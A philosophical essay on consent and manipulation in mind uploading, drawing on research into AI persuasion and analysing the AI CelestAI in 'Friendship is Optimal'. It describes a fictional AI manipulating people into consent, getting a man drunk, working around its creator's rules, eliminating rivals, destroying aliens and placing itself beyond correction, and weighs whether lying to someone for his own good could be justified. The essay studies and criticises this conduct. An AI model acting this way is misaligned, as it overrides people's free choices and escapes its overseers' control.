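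We risk being too quick to call vulnerable people's choices manipulated. Sarah Skwire makes this complaint about a book on marketing tricks, suggesting that its authors see manipulation when consumers merely choose things the authors wouldn't. A doctor who decides that the widow can't consent because she is lonely also takes the decision away from her.

In the third case, an operator wants a whole town to upload. It buys and closes the hospital, the bus company and the grocer. It never lies to anyone. By the second winter, Maria correctly judges that staying would be miserable and agrees to upload.

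If she knows who closed the hospital, her beliefs are true and nothing is hidden, so the trickery and hidden-influence accounts don't explain what is wrong here. The pressure account explains it better. Political scientists have studied similar tactics, such as redrawing voting districts, which William Riker called "structuring the world so you can win". Some philosophers prefer to use the word "manipulation" only for interference with a person's mind.

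The operator removed Maria's acceptable alternatives to get her to agree, which is coercion or very close to it. A gangster who burns down a shop and then makes the shopkeeper a fair offer for the land hasn't obtained a voluntary sale. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. That may not hold in general, but it fits the shopkeeper's case, and it fits Maria's if she had a right to keep the life the operator wrecked.

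| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but selected facts | Yes, if she can't easily find out what is missing | Yes, if the selection misleads her | No |
| An honest offer to a dying or lonely person | No | No | No, unless somebody adds a cost for refusing |
| Life outside made unbearable on purpose | Only if she doesn't know who did it | Only if she is misled about the cause or her options | Yes, and coercion if no acceptable alternative is left |

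### When the persuader is far better at it

The clinic's most persuasive salesperson might soon be an AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7.

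The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

This is still far from persuading someone to give up her body. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with a stranger about public policy, and the shift the AI produced mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again five to ten months later. But that fading would not protect Maria if the clinic scanned her the same afternoon. It is a good reason to make her wait several months, keep the salesman away from her during that time, and then ask her again.

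Also, no one has shown that an AI can read a person's character and choose the words she is least able to resist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One team found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while another found that personalisation had only small effects.

A persuader could be much better than any of these, but a gap in ability doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A patient can still agree to chemotherapy even though his oncologist knows far more than he does. The problem arises when the persuader could have got either answer. Suppose uploading would suit 500 of 1,000 people by their own standards. An ordinary adviser gets a yes from 400 of those 500 and from 100 of the rest, so there is an 80 per cent chance that uploading suits someone who says yes. If a persuader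 gets a yes from 490 people in each group, that chance falls to 50 per cent. This is the same as the proportion in the whole group, so a yes reflects what the persuader wanted and gives no evidence that uploading suits the person.

A far more capable adviser could still respect Maria by telling her only what she would want to know. Her consent might then be valid. But she couldn't check that the adviser was doing this, since an equally capable manipulator would seem just as honest to her. She would need protection that doesn't depend on her judgement, such as a second adviser of equal ability with no stake in her answer, or inspectors who can see how the clinic trains its adviser and what behaviour it rewards.

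The clinic's software might try thousands of messages and keep the ones that produced the most uploads, and so learn to frighten widows without anyone having planned it. The clinic couldn't excuse itself by saying that the software has no intentions, because the people who chose its goal could have foreseen what it would learn. Philosophers disagree about whether to call what the program does manipulation. Michael Klenk would, because he thinks manipulating someone means influencing her without caring whether the method shows her any reason to do as the manipulator wishes.

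### Giving reasons and exploiting flaws

Two readers of "Friendship is Optimal" argued online about how far a superior mind may go in changing somebody. They were discussing Lars, an uploaded character who lives for simple pleasures and doesn't want to live any other way. One reader thought Lars was wasting his life and that a better AI would have helped him outgrow those pleasures. The other thought an AI could offer Lars reasons to change but had to leave him alone if they didn't persuade him.

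The defender of Lars distinguished two ways of changing a mind. An AI may tell Lars facts he doesn't know, point out that his preferences conflict, or show him a new moral argument. If he changes as a result, he is still recognisably himself. But the AI may not hum a tune that happens to overwrite one of his preferences through a flaw in his brain. The distinction is a moral one, based on people's preferences about how others may change them, and the defender admitted that it doesn't exist in nature.

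The critic replied that the line would stop nothing, because no mind is perfectly consistent and any inconsistency can be exploited. A clever enough AI could point out one conflict, wait for Lars to resolve it, then point out another, until he wanted whatever it had planned. Every step would count as giving a reason. Lars could not define "hacking" precisely enough to forbid it, and the AI would reach the same result by a permitted route. The critic saw no rational reason to prefer one route if both led to the same result.

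The critic is right that we can't judge the process one step at a time. If Lars has a thousand inconsistencies in his views and the AI chooses which twenty to mention and in what order, it has chosen where he ends up. But there can still be a line between persuasion and manipulation, because clear cases can exist on both sides of the unclear ones. When someone gives Lars honest reasons, whether he changes his mind depends on how good the reasons are, and he may find an answer to them. An AI that could lead him to any conclusion it chose isn't helping him follow reasons, even if everything it says is true.

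One check is to tell Lars the whole route in advance, including where it leads and why the AI wants him to go there. Good reasons should still persuade him once he knows this. The check isn't perfect, because people turn down changes they would later be glad of. The defender himself said he would avoid any activity he expected to reverse his preferences. The critic called this a sensible habit that can lead to a worse life. Both can be right, since Lars may be making a mistake that nobody else is entitled to correct by trickery.

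### Changing an uploaded person's values with her agreement

The dispute matters more after uploading, when an operator may be able to change a preference directly. Suppose Maria misses her sister, who stayed behind, and accepts the operator's offer to remove the longing.

People agree to something similar when they take antidepressants, and a gambler might be delighted to lose his craving. So an edit isn't wrong just because it changes what someone wants. But her earlier consent to uploading doesn't cover it, because she agreed to have her mind moved, not altered. The operator needs new consent that meets all the same conditions, several of which are harder to meet this time. The operator controls her surroundings, so it may have caused the distress it now offers to cure, for instance by cutting her calls with her sister to five minutes a month. Her approval afterwards proves little, because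 an edit that removes the longing may also remove her reason for regretting the edit.

Small edits can also add up. Maria might agree to miss her sister a little less, then to care a little less about the world outside, and so on through twenty changes. Each edit alters the person who is asked to agree to the next one. The Maria who first uploaded might have been horrified by the result, even though she agreed to every change. Her operator could guard against this by saving a statement of her values on the day she arrived and showing her, before each edit, how far she has already moved from it. It should also make each change reversible for a trial period and let someone outside its control ask her about the change.

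The objection is to an operator that gets her to agree to whatever makes her easier to look after. We would object to a nursing home that sedated its residents for the same reason. Her values can still change, since after three hundred years she may have good reasons to care about different things.

### Harm to people who refuse

When nearly everyone uploads, the people who stay behind can lose a great deal without agreeing to it. They lose daily contact with their families. Hospitals and schools close because they have no staff, and a farmer may have nobody to repair his tractor.

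One person's decision to upload can lead others to follow. Suppose a village has 100 people, and only one of them wants to upload for her own sake. A second would leave if one neighbour had left, a third if two had, and so on. Once the first goes, they all go, although the other 99 would have stayed if she had. They may be happy together in the computer, so the result isn't necessarily bad. But an operator that knew the order would have to persuade only one person to get all of them. Such influence is plausible, since many more people in Weijers's survey were attracted to the experience machine if their family and friends had already entered theirs.

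Leaving doesn't usually wrong the people left behind. If Maria's sister emigrated to Australia, Maria might be heartbroken, but she would have no right to demand that her sister stay. The same goes for uploading, with the same exceptions. A father who uploads and leaves his ten-year-old daughter with nobody to look after her has abandoned her, as he would have by moving to Australia.

Using relatives' departures to break down a person's refusal is different. An operator might upload a man's wife first because it knows he will follow, or let uploaded children speak to their parents only if the parents book a scan. If an employer recruited a worker's family one by one and then stopped their letters home, we would say it was using them to pressure him. Those who stay have a strong claim to open communication with uploaded relatives, and to enough doctors and supplies that refusing remains a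 bearable choice. If the operator has taken over most of the economy, only it can provide them.

Even a sincere offer can make a person worse off. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1992 that removing the option of euthanasia could free patients from family pressure to use it. An old woman whose children pay for her care might feel similar pressure once uploading is available, because she would have to justify not uploading. A critic could fairly object that banning uploading to spare her this pressure would condemn to death people who want to upload. It would be better to guarantee her care whatever she decides, so that refusing costs her family nothing.

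### If a lie would save someone's life

A consequentialist can accept everything said so far about consent and still defend deceiving people into uploading. Suppose Joe is 45 and refuses because he believes, wrongly as we have granted, that the scan would kill him. He will live another 35 years if he stays as he is, or 1,000 good years if he uploads. Telling him that the scan is a routine check-up would deceive him for one afternoon and give him 965 more years.

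Someone can accept this argument and still think Joe's wishes matter. He wants to live and is refusing only because of a factual mistake, and some philosophers have argued that intervention can be legitimate when a choice isn't fully voluntary. The lie would also save him from death and give him centuries to make his own decisions. He would very probably be grateful, and a good enough algorithm might be able to predict this. Hardly any philosopher thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator could trick a terrorist into revealing where she had hidden a bomb, most of us would want him to do it. Someone who accepts that lie to save the last 35 years of a stranger's life needs to explain why saving 965 years of Joe's wouldn't also justify lying.

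One difference is that the terrorist is about to kill other people, while Joe is deciding about himself. This difference matters in medical ethics. Doctors may not give a blood transfusion to a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses it on religious grounds, even to save her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reason can't always be that the transfusion would ruin her life. Some Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood but not that a forced transfusion would damn them, and forcing it on them is still a clear violation. Massimo Renzo's explanation is that someone who manipulates a person for her own good makes her happiness his goal but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

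Joe's case is harder than the Witness's because Joe has his facts wrong. Even so, current medical practice doesn't let a doctor force useful surgery on a competent man who refuses it because of a misunderstanding, though the doctor can explain again. An AI clever enough to deceive Joe ought to be very good at explaining, and if he still refuses after hearing the truth, he may have a deeper reason than a factual mistake. This reply fails only if there isn't time to explain, for instance when Joe has ten minutes to live. The case for deceiving him is strongest then, especially if he has never said what he would want.

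It also matters whether the manipulation serves a decision the person has already made. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave a violent partner, and when she wavers, Irving manipulates her into going through with it. Many people would say he did the right thing, though an honest method would have been better. Someone who has planned for years to upload and panics in the waiting room is in a similar position. But doctors must respect a change of mind, and a patient may panic because she is thinking clearly about the procedure for the first time. If she can wait, the clinic should send her home and ask again later.

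Outside a thought experiment, someone who deceives Joe into uploading can't stipulate that the upload will still be Joe. If the many philosophers who think uploading is death are right, a clinic that lies to Joe to save him has killed him without letting him decide whether to take the risk. A consequentialist has to count that possibility, along with the fear of everyone who learns that the clinic lies to patients for their own good.

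If survival is certain, both sides have something uncomfortable to accept. People who say the clinic must not lie have to accept that Joe will die centuries earlier than he needed to, and that he might have thanked the liar. They can't make this easier by supposing that he would have been miserable. Consequentialists have to accept that the same reasoning would justify secretly transfusing the Jehovah's Witness and, when lying fails, dragging Joe to the scanner. They also have to accept that nobody could rely on what they said about uploading, since they would say whatever got people to agree.

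A middle position is that deceiving Joe always wrongs him, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that wrong. Someone who holds it has to say how many years would justify a lie, and whether a larger number would justify force. She also has to use an honest method whenever one would work. If she lies to Joe, she owes him the truth once he is safe, and she can't edit away his anger when he hears it.

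## Judging the uploading AI in "Friendship is Optimal"

The AI in "Friendship is Optimal" may not upload anyone without their consent, but it is extremely good at getting people to agree. By the end, nearly everyone on Earth has moved into its computer. Some agreed after a fair offer, and others after tricks that would be criminal if a salesman used them. If we grant that an uploaded person is still the same person, uploading didn't kill any of them, so a reader who thinks the AI did wrong has to identify some other wrong.

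### The story

A writer who calls himself Iceman published the story in November 2012 on FIMFiction, a site for fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, one of his aims was to draw attention to AI safety.

Hanna, an expert on artificial intelligence, runs Hofvarpnir Studios. For an earlier game, the studio built an AI called Loki, which it shut down when Loki showed signs of wanting to take over the world. The toy company Hasbro now hires the studio to make an online pony game, and Hanna builds CelestAI to run it. CelestAI appears to players as the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and its only goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. Hanna also forbids it to coerce anyone into uploading, and it must get a person's spoken or written consent before it uploads them or alters their mind.

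CelestAI soon invents a way to upload people, in a process that destroys the body. The uploaded person wakes as a pony in Equestria, in a world called a "shard" that is designed to suit the people who live in it. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill. David, who is lonely, agrees to upload after CelestAI plays on his failures with women. Rachel, a girl with an abusive mother, runs away from her to an uploading centre. Lars, who made his money from the uploading business and thinks ponies are girly, agrees while drunk.

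Meanwhile CelestAI gets rid of possible rivals. It hacks websites to delete Hanna's published research and talks programmers who could build another AI into uploading. It also destroys an AI about to release a plague that would have twisted everyone's face into something like a smile.

The people who leave include those who did essential jobs, so life outside gets steadily worse. The last man on Earth dies without ever agreeing to upload. CelestAI then turns the planet, with all its remaining life, into computer hardware, and its probes set off to do the same to other worlds. CelestAI compares whatever it finds there with the definition of "human" in its program. One alien species fits, although most people wouldn't call its members human, and CelestAI decides to bring them into Equestria. It destroys the beings that don't fit and uses their matter to run the game.

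### What an author can settle

Iceman can make almost any fact true in his story. He can decide that David survives the scan that destroys his brain, that CelestAI reads people's values correctly, and that rival AIs would have killed everyone. He can even supply numbers, as when David compares two payments he received in "bits", Equestria's currency, and wonders whether an insight really made him four times happier than good sex.

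It is less clear that an author can decide what is right and wrong in a story. David Hume observed in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* that readers easily put up with an old poem's mistaken science but can't share its feelings when the poet admires something vicious. Kendall Walton sharpened the point in 1994 by imagining a story whose narrator says that Giselda was right to kill her baby, because it was a girl. Readers accept that Giselda killed the baby but not that she was right, even in the story, and they usually conclude that the narrator has horrible opinions.

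Tamar Gendler called this "the puzzle of imaginative resistance" in a 2000 paper. She argued that readers can imagine such a world but don't want to, because they suspect the author of recommending the same view about real babies. Others think the resistance arises because moral facts depend on ordinary ones. Once an author has told us that a healthy baby was killed for being a girl, he can't also decide whether killing her was wrong. Genre may matter too. In 2014 Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada reported that people were more willing to accept a sacrifice as right within the story when they read it as an Aztec myth than when they read it as a police procedural.

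We can judge CelestAI without settling this dispute, because we want to know what to think of a real AI that behaved like this. Even if Iceman could make a drunk man's yes valid consent in Equestria, that wouldn't make it valid anywhere else.

An author can change a moral verdict by changing the facts of the story. If Lars had spent a year begging to upload, and had asked CelestAI for a stiff drink on the day because needles frighten him, most of us would judge the drink differently. But Iceman can't change our verdict by keeping the events as they are and adding that Lars's consent was valid.

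Hanna is in the same position as the author. Her program counts saying the right words as consent, however drunk or confused the speaker is. That definition determines what CelestAI will do, but it has no more moral authority than Giselda's narrator. CelestAI also claims that its conduct isn't unethical by human standards, but TV Tropes points out that it never says which humans it means.

### Ponies, nanomachines and tone

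A reader's verdict can also come from the way the story is told. Many adults find the ponies embarrassing. Readers who hate the idea of waking up with hooves can imagine that CelestAI satisfies values through friendship and sailing boats, or whatever else they love. If the scenario then seems delightful, they were objecting to the ponies.

She may still have a complaint on behalf of people who don't like boats. CelestAI has a cure for death but gives it only to people who will live as ponies. A mission hospital that treated only patients who converted would be open to the same criticism, even if patients were free to go elsewhere and most of those it treated came to enjoy the worship.

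The machines that eat the Earth affect readers in a similar way. They are what science fiction fans call "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanomachines, and it is hard to think well of anything that spreads it. But the important question is whether anyone lives on the planet. If CelestAI used grey goo to turn an uninhabited Mars into a computer, the most we could object to would be the loss of some scenery.

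If an upload is the same person as the original, Lars, David and billions of others are still alive, although *Homo sapiens* has disappeared as a biological species. TV Tropes files the story under "Downer Ending" because humanity goes extinct, which sounds as if everyone had died. The loss of the species may be sad in its own right, as it would be if everyone chose to have no children, but it isn't a mass killing.

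The story's tone can also hide a terrible act, CelestAI's destruction of aliens. Equestria is bright, its residents are cheerful, and most of the characters we get to know are humans, whom CelestAI treats with great attention. We never meet the aliens, so a reader can finish the story in a good mood without having thought about them.

### Uploading as such

To find out which charges against CelestAI depend on uploading, we can replace the computer with a distant island. Suppose the island is rich, CelestAI governs it, and its doctors can cure anything, including old age. People who move there can write home but can never return. Everything else in the story stays the same.

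We then have no objection to uploading itself. An island that accepts dying patients at their request does them a favour, and so does CelestAI when it uploads such patients.

Rachel is a harder case because she is a child. If she reached the island after running away from a violent mother, its government would be right to shelter her. We would still expect someone to check her story, look for a kinder relative, and ask whether she understood that she could never go home. All of this applies to her upload, and the checks are more urgent because nobody can undo it.

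### The drunk man's consent

CelestAI gets Lars drunk at one of its centres, where he has a single virtual beer. TV Tropes notes a suggestion that CelestAI also put a lot of alcohol into his bloodstream. He then says the words CelestAI's program requires.

In nineteenth-century ports such as San Francisco, men known as crimps did much the same thing. They drugged sailors or got them drunk and delivered them to captains who were short of crew, and the sailors woke up at sea. This was kidnapping, even if some of the sailors grew to love the sea, and people can see that it was wrong without having an opinion about computers.

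The charge therefore still holds after the move to the island, and it doesn't depend on the secret injection. If Lars had got drunk by himself and wandered in, a decent official would have sent him home to sleep. CelestAI knew what condition he was in because it had arranged it.

### Arranged circumstances

Lars complains to CelestAI that manipulating events until he has to upload amounts to coercion. CelestAI replies that it isn't coercion under its program's definition. By then Lars has good reason to be angry. CelestAI has forced him to come to a centre to talk, and his money is losing value because the people who might have sold him things are leaving.

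CelestAI wrongs Lars if it uses other people's departures to break down his refusal, but the people who leave freely don't wrong him. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI can arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload. Having this ability isn't wrong in itself, but CelestAI uses it on Lars.

CelestAI persuades David by telling him that attractive women chase "bad boys" and that people have lied to him all his life about wanting someone nice. Iceman leaves open whether this is true. If CelestAI knows it is false, it has lied to a lonely man about his prospects to get him to leave home for good. If it is true, CelestAI has still chosen the fact most likely to make him despair, when it could have helped him find company where he was. We would also think badly of a French Foreign Legion recruiter who gave the same speech.

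Some people in Equestria may have chosen to upload without being manipulated. The dying patients had an obvious reason to accept, and CelestAI may have told them only the truth.

### Altered minds

CelestAI changes every mind it uploads. New arrivals can immediately walk on four legs, know what a flick of the ears means, and find other ponies attractive. We would be grateful if the island's doctors could teach us the language with an injection. We would be less happy if the injection also made us sexually attracted to the locals, unless the doctors had told us beforehand. So the objection to these changes depends on what people knew when they agreed to upload, and Lars, at least, was in no state to understand what he was agreeing to.

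What happens to Lars afterwards is worse. He spends a miserable first month as a pony called Hoppy Times, then learns that CelestAI could have changed him to enjoy it, and that he would have refused if it had offered at the start. He asks why it didn't set things up so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI only stares at him, and he realises that it has done just that. He agrees, and CelestAI changes his brain.

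We would condemn the island's government if it let a newcomer suffer for a month so that he would ask for a drug to make him like the place. Lars's happiness after the change does not excuse how he was changed, just as Maria's approval of an edit would not excuse the edit. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI can make changes only to people who want them "at their fundamental level". But this rule offers little protection, because only CelestAI can check what Lars wanted at that level.

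### People who refuse

CelestAI never physically forces anyone to upload. The last man on Earth refuses for the rest of his life and dies human. CelestAI treats people who refuse better than most conquerors have, if we judge only by the use of force.

But it leaves them in a ruined world. Defoloce's spin-off, "Friendship is Optimal: Always Say No", is set among them. Its hero, Greg, travels through a largely empty country, helping other people reach the uploading centres but refusing to upload himself. TV Tropes describes a growing list of injuries as his missions become more dangerous, while CelestAI keeps trying to get him to upload. Greg plainly doesn't object to others uploading, since he risks his life to get them there, but he doesn't want it for himself.

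An island doesn't usually have to run hospitals in the countries its immigrants came from. If people left freely, the charge of neglect is weak. It is much stronger if the island deliberately emptied those countries, because whoever wrecks a place has to help the people still living there. It is stronger still if helping takes almost no effort. CelestAI can rebuild planets, so it could have kept a few clinics open for one old man. But the clinics would also have made it easier for him to keep refusing, which gave CelestAI a reason not to provide them.

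### Aliens, animals and companions

The aliens are the clearest victims in the story. CelestAI kills them, and they never agreed to anything. Even if an upload is the same person as the original, that doesn't help the aliens, because CelestAI doesn't upload them. If the island's navy exterminated the people of other islands to make room for more houses, no amount of happiness at home would excuse it. TV Tropes asks how many species and civilisations CelestAI has destroyed by the end, and the number is still growing, since CelestAI intends to use all the matter in the universe.

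CelestAI tests whether beings match Hanna's definition, not whether they can suffer or value anything. Some of the aliens who fail may be no more intelligent than moss, but a civilisation that writes poetry could fail too. The animals left on Earth also fail, although a dog can certainly suffer.

CelestAI also makes new people. *varieties of doom*, an essay on the ways AI could go badly, discusses the ponies that CelestAI creates as friends for each uploaded person. These ponies are full people with as much moral worth as anybody else, and they exist only as the cast of someone else's life. David's companion Butterscotch starts as a simpler program that other ponies often bully, which gives David the chance to defend her. CelestAI later gives her a mind of her own and removes some of the bullying from her past.

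Parents sometimes have a second child to keep the first one company, and we don't usually think they wrong the child. But they don't design her to adore her brother, and she can grow up and leave. If Butterscotch loves David because CelestAI built her to, she has less freedom than that child. She may also be glad to exist, and she wouldn't have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that her creation harmed her. The objection to creating companions is stronger if CelestAI lets people mistreat them. CelestAI satisfies values without judging them, so a reader on TV Tropes asks what would stop a psychopath in his own shard from torturing such beings for ever. The story has no such scene, and the answer depends on what "friendship" rules out.

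| Charge | Does it stand if Equestria is a distant country? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading as such | No | Nothing needs to change once we grant survival |
| Consent from a drunk man | Yes | Asking Lars again when he is sober, before the scan |
| Arranged circumstances | Yes, where CelestAI arranged them to get a yes | Honest offers, and a decent life for people who decline |
| Altered minds | Yes, unless people knew of the changes and freely agreed | Full disclosure, and no suffering used to produce a request |
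| Neglect of those who refuse | Yes, as far as CelestAI caused their hardship | Food, medicine and company outside Equestria |
| Destruction of aliens | Yes | Leaving inhabited worlds alone |
| Companions made to order | Yes, though it is the least certain | Letting them refuse, leave and live for their own purposes |

### What can be said for CelestAI

CelestAI ends death from disease and old age. More than 50 million people died in 2012, the year Iceman published the story, and many of them would have desperately wanted what CelestAI offers. A critic who discusses only Lars leaves out nearly everyone CelestAI saved.

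This defence covers the people who said yes to a fair offer, and CelestAI needed no tricks to save them. If 5 billion of the world's 7 billion people would have uploaded after hearing the truth, the benefit of the tricks is the extra life of the other 2 billion, which is still enormous. A strict consequentialist may well think it justifies tricks such as getting a great many people drunk. But he also has to subtract the lives the aliens lost, and one populous planet could outweigh all 7 billion humans.

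CelestAI's defenders can also point to its rivals. Loki might have conquered the world, and the smiling plague would presumably have been worse than anything that happens to Lars. TV Tropes finds hints that Hanna largely foresaw what CelestAI would do and launched it because a less friendly AI would otherwise have come first, which is a real danger in Iceman's story.

That is a good defence of Hanna, but not of everything CelestAI does. If the only way off a sinking ship is to row to a tyrant's island, the captain should row there, but that doesn't excuse the tyrant. The danger from rivals justifies some of CelestAI's actions, such as destroying the plague AI and perhaps deleting the research. It doesn't justify the alcohol, because nothing suggests that Lars was about to build a dangerous machine. Nor does it show that CelestAI had to destroy the aliens who had no machines.

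### Utopia or horror

Readers have disagreed about the story from the start. Gwern Branwen reports in *MLP*, his essay on the cartoon, that they split about evenly between seeing it as a utopia and as "a particularly horrifying dystopia". He hasn't counted them, but he says a typical reaction was that Equestria would be hell and still better than our world today.

That reaction makes sense, because a world can be better than ours without being good. A commenter on *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi*, a LessWrong post, calls the story a utopia and would choose its world over ours because much of value survives there and lots of people seem satisfied. The commenter adds that this doesn't make it the best possible world. *Friendship is Optimal (2016)*, a blog post named after the story, describes it as horror but makes almost the same comparison. Its writer thinks humanity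 got absurdly lucky in the story, since most careless attempts to build a godlike AI would have left nobody alive. The writer would be happy for a superintelligence to offer people ponies, with tighter rules of consent and some ethical limits.

The two readers may disagree about little except the label. Both can object to how CelestAI treated Lars, just as a refugee can prefer her new country to the one she fled and still say that its police are corrupt.

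TV Tropes claims that some fans needed to be told that the story is cosmic horror rather than wish fulfilment. Iceman may well have meant it as horror, but an author's intention doesn't determine whether the events are bad, just as the narrator's approval doesn't determine whether Giselda did right. A fan who likes Equestria may have overlooked the aliens, or she may have noticed everything and decided she would go anyway.

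In a 2023 post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman says he is still proud of the story but treats it as a product of its time that didn't predict how AI would turn out. He rejects the fear that training an AI system by gradually adjusting its neural network would create something inside it with a secret goal of its own. If he is right, AI won't become dangerous in that way, but CelestAI has no secret goal and is dangerous because it does exactly what Hanna's program tells it to do. His change of mind also concerns only how likely such an AI is, not whether it would be acting badly.

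### Three ways of being a bad actor

People who call an AI a bad actor may mean that it does wrong, has a dangerous goal, or deserves blame.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates wrongdoing from blame in his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*. In his view, whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the agent's motive. Suppose a doctor hates his patient and gives her the correct drug while hoping she reacts badly to it. He has still done what he ought to do. But his motive changes what Scanlon calls the meaning of the act, and she would want another doctor if she found out.

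We can therefore say that CelestAI acted wrongly even if we don't know whether it has feelings or intends anything as we do. The reasons against drugging Lars are that he is a competent adult, he has refused, and nobody can undo the scan, and none of these depends on what CelestAI feels or intends.

A list of CelestAI's acts is not enough to judge its goal, because a dangerous agent may behave well for years. CelestAI asks humans for consent, but when it meets beings that its program doesn't classify as human, it takes their planet apart without asking. If it cared about consent because unwilling people have a claim not to be used, it would hesitate over unwilling aliens too. Only the restriction that Hanna wrote protects Lars, and CelestAI works around it whenever it can.

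CelestAI can be compared with Prime Intellect, the computer in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he put online in 2002. Prime Intellect must obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids it to let a human being come to harm. It discovers how to rewrite physical reality and makes everyone immortal almost overnight, without asking. It tricks people far less than CelestAI does, because it doesn't need their agreement. But it won't let them die, while CelestAI will let a resident of Equestria die if she asks and it is convinced that death would satisfy her values. In this respect CelestAI treats people better. Both machines protect only what their rules define as human, and in both stories alien life is harmed as a result.

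It is much harder to say whether CelestAI deserves blame. TV Tropes calls it "obliviously evil", because its program doesn't let it take the consequences into account, but also says that it understands human morality perfectly well. Both can be true if CelestAI knows what we would call wrong but uses that knowledge only to persuade us.

R. Jay Wallace argued in 1994 that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she can grasp moral reasons and control what she does in light of them. CelestAI seems to have the first ability but not the second, so on this account we shouldn't blame it. Scanlon's account allows blame in more cases. He thinks blaming someone means judging that her attitudes have damaged her relationship with others, and changing one's own attitude to her accordingly. For example, we might stop trusting or confiding in a friend who mocked us at a party. Someone who can't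 see why other people matter may still have attitudes that justify this response.

CelestAI tells people that its friendship serves a purpose but is no less real. Many human friendships are useful too. But we can't safely confide in a friend who would get us drunk to obtain our signature, and Lars can conclude this without deciding whether CelestAI has a guilty mind. He can't act on that conclusion, though, because CelestAI runs the world he lives in and can change what he thinks of his friends.

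Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offer a way to avoid the question in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can alter the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, one that kills a patient and one that cures a patient, and argue that we can classify both acts before we learn which agent is human. On their view, an artificial agent can be accountable for evil without being responsible in a way that would make blame or punishment appropriate. Being accountable means that it is the source of the evil and that we should correct, isolate or delete it.

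They call an agent evil if any of its actions crosses the moral threshold we have set. By that definition CelestAI is plainly evil, but so is almost everybody. Their advice about what to do next is more useful than the label, but nobody in Equestria can follow it because CelestAI controls every machine on which somebody might try to correct it.

If CelestAI isn't to blame, Hanna may be. She wrote a consent rule that a drunk man could satisfy and a definition of "human" that left most of the universe unprotected. The threat from rival AIs excuses her haste, but she may still have been careless. According to TV Tropes, one of the things she values most after she uploads is not having made a terrible mistake. That gives CelestAI, which is built to satisfy values, a reason to hide the aliens' fate from her. Iceman doesn't say that it lies to her, but she would have no way of finding out if it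 did.

CelestAI hadn't harmed anybody when Hanna switched it on. But an engineer who had read its program that day could have told her that it was unsafe for anyone who didn't meet its definition of a human, and for anyone who did but wanted to say no.
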